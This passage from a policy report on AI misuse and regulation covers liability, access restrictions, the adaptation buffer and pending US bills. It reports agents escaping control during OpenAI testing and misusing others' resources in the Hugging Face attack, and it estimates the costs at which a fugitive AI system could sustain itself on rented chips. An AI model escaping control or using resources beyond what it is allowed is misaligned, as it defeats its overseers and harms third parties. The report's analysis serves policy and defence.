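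Neither claim depends on what the agents intended. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual protections, in a flawed environment. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI also told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. If that is right, the problem in the worked example has already occurred in practice.

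OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and open effort to understand the problem. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosures support his factual claim, but it may not be a strong legal defence. In a 1932 negligence case, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions. California's claims are not for negligence, but a judge might find the same reasoning persuasive.

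The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, but no court has ruled yet. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the total for 80 incidents would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation per person misled, which would make the total $5 billion for a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders that would change how the company tests models. Such orders may matter most, since they would turn voluntary precautions into a legal duty.

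A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of damages stops growing once a potential catastrophe would exceed that amount. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts should add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The Hugging Face attack seems to qualify. But if an open-weight model were running on servers that it paid for itself, the victims might find nobody to sue except the original developer, who would perhaps be in another country and have a licence that disclaims responsibility.

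### How much do scarce chips help?

If neither instructions nor courts reliably restrain such a system, the best remaining protection may be that a few companies own most of the chips. A system that left its developer's servers would have to rent chips, so it would leave payment records, and the chips' owner could cut it off. It would also have trouble growing, and a few rented servers would not be enough to cause harm that, as Barnett notes, may take a great deal of running time.

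Running costs limit AI systems that act on their own, but these costs keep falling. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, the roughly 18 H100s that Kimi K3 needs would cost $36 an hour, or about $315,000 a year. A system would have to earn that much to keep running, though one set of chips can serve several copies at once. If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, the annual cost will be between $32,000 and $63,000 after one year and between $3,000 and $13,000 after two, which is less than a single freelance programmer earns.

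As AI systems become cheaper to run, the barrier to a fugitive system surviving is likely to fall within a few years. The barrier to it overpowering everyone else should last longer, because the leading developers will have far more chips and better models to use against it.

Neither barrier applies to a system that keeps running on the computers it started on. The strongest unreleased models run inside the largest data centres, and the 1,200 agents in July did not need to earn money or rent a server. Concentrated compute limits such systems only if its owners notice what the systems are doing and switch them off.

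## What can replace a barrier that has gone?

Once AI has made a skill or an hour of labour cheap, governments can rarely make it expensive again, but they can replace the lost barrier. They can pass and enforce a law, have somebody build a new barrier such as a check on orders, or keep the most capable models away from most users. They can also assume that attackers will get the capability and prepare defences that reduce the harm. Each replacement works only under certain conditions and takes time to set up.

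### Acting early

Surden advises lawmakers to start before a new technology is widespread. They should ask which barrier it lowers, which unwanted acts that barrier has been preventing, and what else could prevent those acts without restricting other uses. His test case in 2007 was the radio tag, a chip that a scanner can read through a bag or a wall. Every can of a given brand of soda has the same barcode, so nobody can trace a discarded can to its buyer. A radio tag can give each can its own number. Surden suggested that legislators could forbid companies to link purchases to people before the tags spread. They could also require encryption in every tag, which would deliberately make tracing difficult again.

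If a rule starts before the old barrier goes, people still have some protection afterwards. The rule can also be narrower than the barrier. The effort of searching paper court files stopped dishonest debt collectors, but it also stopped historians and journalists. A court that is about to put its files online can remove the bank details and publish the rest.

This advice is harder to follow with AI. A radio tag lowers one or two barriers, while a language model lowers the barriers to almost any work done at a computer, so nobody can list in advance everything those barriers have prevented. Lawmakers also have to act on a harm that few people have suffered yet. Surden thinks it helps if the people at risk ask the government to preserve a protection they already have rather than create a new right.

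### Laws and built barriers

A law can replace a resource barrier if the authorities can identify offenders, and if those offenders have something to lose and live where a court can reach them. Fraudsters who work abroad often meet none of these conditions. In such cases, a legislature can instead place the duty on a company that can prevent the offence. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that American law limits a cardholder's liability for fraud to $50, which gives card companies a reason to invest in security.

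They also describe a case in which a purpose-built barrier replaced the effort of writing. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to the state of Idaho about its Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them that GPT-2 had written them. The US government's website for public comments now uses CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A barrier like this lasts only while the puzzles are hard for software, and AI has become much better at solving them.

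A built barrier therefore works best where attackers can't alter it or get around it. The Arc Institute left some viruses out of the training data for its genome model, Evo 2, but this gave only weak protection because the model's weights are public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers trained the model further and gave it a modest ability of the kind the omission was supposed to prevent. Customers can't alter the screening software on a DNA supplier's computers, but they may find a supplier that doesn't screen.

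### When is it right to restrict a capability?

Controlling access to models is the most disputed replacement, because it affects honest users as well as attackers. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages: a person acquires a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces whatever response the victims and authorities are able to make. Restricting access prevents the harm altogether if it works, but whoever applies the restriction knows little about the user's intentions. A question about how to break into a particular network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. Police who investigate a break-in afterwards have much more evidence.

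For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures at later stages. They think restrictions on capabilities are justified when the potential harm is great, other measures are insufficient, and the restrictions can target misuse without blocking much legitimate use. In a shorter summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they say the case is strongest when "some or all" of these conditions hold, so a severe enough harm might justify even a blunt restriction.

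Their method for weighing a restriction multiplies two ratios. In a simplified form, it is

(H / V) × (a / b)

where H is the total harm from misuse, V is the total value of legitimate use, a is the share of the harm that the restriction prevents, and b is the share of the legitimate value that it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs.

Suppose that people who misuse a chatbot for hacking do $10 million of damage a year, and that legitimate questions about computer security are worth $20 million a year to the people who ask them. The ratio of harm to legitimate value, H/V, is then 0.5. A filter that prevents 80 per cent of the damage and blocks 5 per cent of the legitimate value has an a/b of 16, so the product of the two ratios is 8. This filter prevents $8 million of damage and blocks $1 million of legitimate value. A cruder filter that prevents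 the same damage but blocks half of the legitimate value has a product of 0.8. It does more harm than good, because it blocks $10 million of legitimate value to prevent $8 million of damage.

Open-weight models can reverse the result for the better filter. If nine in ten attackers it stops switch to a model they can download, it prevents only $800,000 of damage. It still costs legitimate users $1 million, unless they can switch as easily.

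Real filters can be quite inaccurate. In 2023 OpenAI's classifier detected 26 per cent of AI-written text but also wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text. Its image generator at the time refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. When academics cannot use the best models, they also lose out, and so does everyone who relies on them to find those models' faults.

Developers can reduce these drawbacks if they judge an account by its pattern of requests instead of a single question, or let researchers apply for wider access, as Anthropic now does in biology. Anderljung and Hazell add that filters work better if the developer keeps their details secret, just as speed cameras work better if drivers don't know where they are. But with secret filters, honest users can't easily find out why they were refused.

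Anderljung and Hazell apply their conditions to AI that predicts toxic molecules and favour restricting it, because an attacker can strike almost anywhere, which makes defence difficult, and because a developer could let approved researchers see results that it withholds from the public. But the researchers who first demonstrated this danger ran their model on a 2015 MacBook, using public data and software. Restricting one company's model would not stop someone who could build another, though Anderljung and Hazell think it is worthwhile to reduce the number of people who could do harm. They are more doubtful about restricting models to prevent targeted phishing, because a fraudulent email can look much like an ordinary marketing email.

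Access controls also work only if developers still control their models, and many developers of biological tools do not. An analysis summarised in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* assessed 57 leading tools in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. It found no correlation between how much a tool could help with misuse and how restricted it was.

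### The adaptation buffer

If a restriction only delays the spread of a capability, its value depends on what people do with the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming or has arrived in the most advanced models, and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

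Toner's argument depends on the difference between monitoring the most advanced AI and keeping one particular ability from terrorists. The most advanced AI keeps getting more expensive to build, so a government can monitor it by concentrating on a few companies. But the cost of any particular ability keeps falling, so a government that wants to keep it from terrorists has to watch more and more people. She compares the second task to controlling nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

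The buffer is long enough if a defence is ready before it ends. The number of months for which attackers have the capability and the defence is unfinished is

D − (W + L + R)

where D is the time the defence takes to deploy, W is the warning before the first capable model appears, L is the usual lag before an equivalent model is freely available, and R is any extra delay from restrictions. A result of zero or less means that the defence is ready in time.

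Suppose a model can break into hospital networks, and an open-weight equivalent follows six months later. Replacing the hospitals' oldest equipment takes 18 months, so if work starts on the day the first model appears, the hospitals are exposed for 12 months. If forecasters give four months' warning and restrictions delay the open model by three months, the exposure falls to five months. A simpler defence that takes six months, such as disconnecting the equipment from the internet, would be ready in time without the warning or the restrictions.

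A defence can also help before it is complete. In the 18-month case with no warning, a third of the hospitals would be ready when the open model appeared if the work went at a steady pace. It therefore makes sense to start with the hospitals where a shutdown would do the most harm.

Toner favours lengthening the buffer both with limited restrictions that delay a model's spread and with better forecasts, among which she counts uplift trials. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Anyone can now download Beam, which outscores human experts on practical virology questions, so this buffer looks close to its end, at least for written advice. The new American rules on DNA orders, one of the defences Toner had in mind, will not take full effect until October 2027.

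*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide what to do before a capability spreads. It assumes the spread will happen and looks for ways to reduce the damage at three points. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements that let police pursue hackers across borders. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the consequences of a successful attempt, as spare equipment and a repair plan do after an attack on a power grid. A company can also leave false documents on its servers so that a thief can't be sure what he has stolen.

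Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and adapt to the warming that will happen anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

### Is restriction too brittle?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They call restrictions meant to stop the spread of AI "brittle" because such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. If a technical advance makes capable models much cheaper to train, the restrictions fail everywhere at once, and a society that relied on them has no other defense ready.

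They accept that nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that freely available models are a few months behind the best ones. To maintain a restriction as that gap closed, a government would have to control open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They point to American encryption policy. The government once treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

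Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have benefited greatly because they can use them to test their own systems thoroughly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of internet attacks were painful and that teenagers brought down some of the largest shopping sites. They also accept that restricting the best models may help for a short time.

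The best reply is that some harms move faster than any defence. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep from spreading because nobody can reliably stop the missiles or limit the destruction. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but well over a million people had already died. Waiting for the first attack before building a defence may be tolerable with software, but it would be a disaster with a new virus. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. She doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to anything similar.

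The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Both want DNA orders screened, though Kapoor and Narayanan list screening under resilience, while Anderljung and Hazell would class it as a restriction on capabilities because it keeps materials from people who might misuse them. They disagree mainly about restricting models. The evidence favours Kapoor and Narayanan on how long a restriction lasts, since open models have recently followed closed ones in hacking ability within four to seven months. But it favours their critics on whether so short a delay is useful, since it can give software makers time to fix flaws. A few months help much less when defences take years to build, so controls on materials then have to provide more of the protection.

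Governments have political reasons to choose restriction even where resilience would work better. A president can give orders to a handful of AI companies, whereas upgrading thousands of hospitals and water systems requires funding from a legislature and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this, and that restricting companies appeals to the government partly because it is easier.

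### What governments have done so far

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. None has become law, and any that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

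| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent organisations verify developers' safety measures |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models must meet government standards, and government evaluators work inside companies |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of the largest models assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
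| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers publish safety frameworks, and developers report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that an earlier version left developers to decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. That version would also have overridden state laws immediately, although the private organisations meant to check developers would have taken years to set up.

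*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which describes the July version, defines acceptable risk similarly to Anderljung and Hazell's calculation. A developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is difficult to apply because somebody has to estimate both, and earlier attempts to quantify biological risk have failed for lack of evidence.

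Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills and the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would require evaluators to test models even before a company used them internally, which could have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and the government could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Violators would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

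Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best models at hacking, anyone could download a model that hacks as well as today's best can 11 to 14 months before those measures applied, even if the bill became law today.

The duties already in force mostly require developers to examine their own models and report what they find. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic was paying for every quarter of an hour of computing in the third quarter of 2026.

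The state laws also define catastrophic risks and safety incidents narrowly. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the privacy think tank FPF, they count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. That leaves out harms such as fraud, which adds up to billions of dollars through many small thefts. FPF also notes that the laws' definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, such as an injury. OpenAI's losses of control during testing may therefore not have counted, since nobody seems to have been hurt. The July version of the FRONTIER Act listed loss of control as an incident in its own right.

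In September, ARI (2026) and other groups told the Senate that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits. The White House's SI Force has since partly met that request by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Developers and attackers abroad

These laws and bills regulate developers, so they affect an attacker in another country only through the model he uses. If he uses an American company's model over the internet, he faces whatever safeguards American law requires. If he downloads a Chinese open-weight model, he faces only the safeguards its developer chose to include, and he can alter them. Bernardi and colleagues expect that some countries will stay permissive even if others make safeguards mandatory.

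Governments can regulate foreign developers more easily if those developers want local customers. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and its duties for the largest models also cover open-weight ones. A Chinese company that sells to European businesses therefore has a reason to comply. But the European Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no business in Europe, even though Europeans could still download its model. California and New York face the same problem with companies that have no presence or customers in those states.

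The American bills would have limited power over a foreign laboratory. The MONITOR Act could deny it a licence to release a model in the United States, but couldn't stop it from publishing the weights in its own country. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would need access to the company's staff and computers, and a laboratory in China could refuse. An American court could hold a foreign developer liable under the SAFE AI Act, but the victims would be unlikely to collect anything unless the developer had assets in the United States.

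The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth could even shorten the adaptation buffer. American companies usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else some warning. If they slowed down and foreign developers didn't, that warning time would shrink, and a new capability might first appear in a model that anyone could download. An international agreement could prevent this, but it would have to include China.

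Defences at the target help no matter where the attacker lives or whose model he runs. A hospital with patched software and working backups is harder to damage from any country. But these defences cost money, and the places Kapoor and Narayanan describe as poorly defended, including schools, hospitals and small government agencies, are often short of it.
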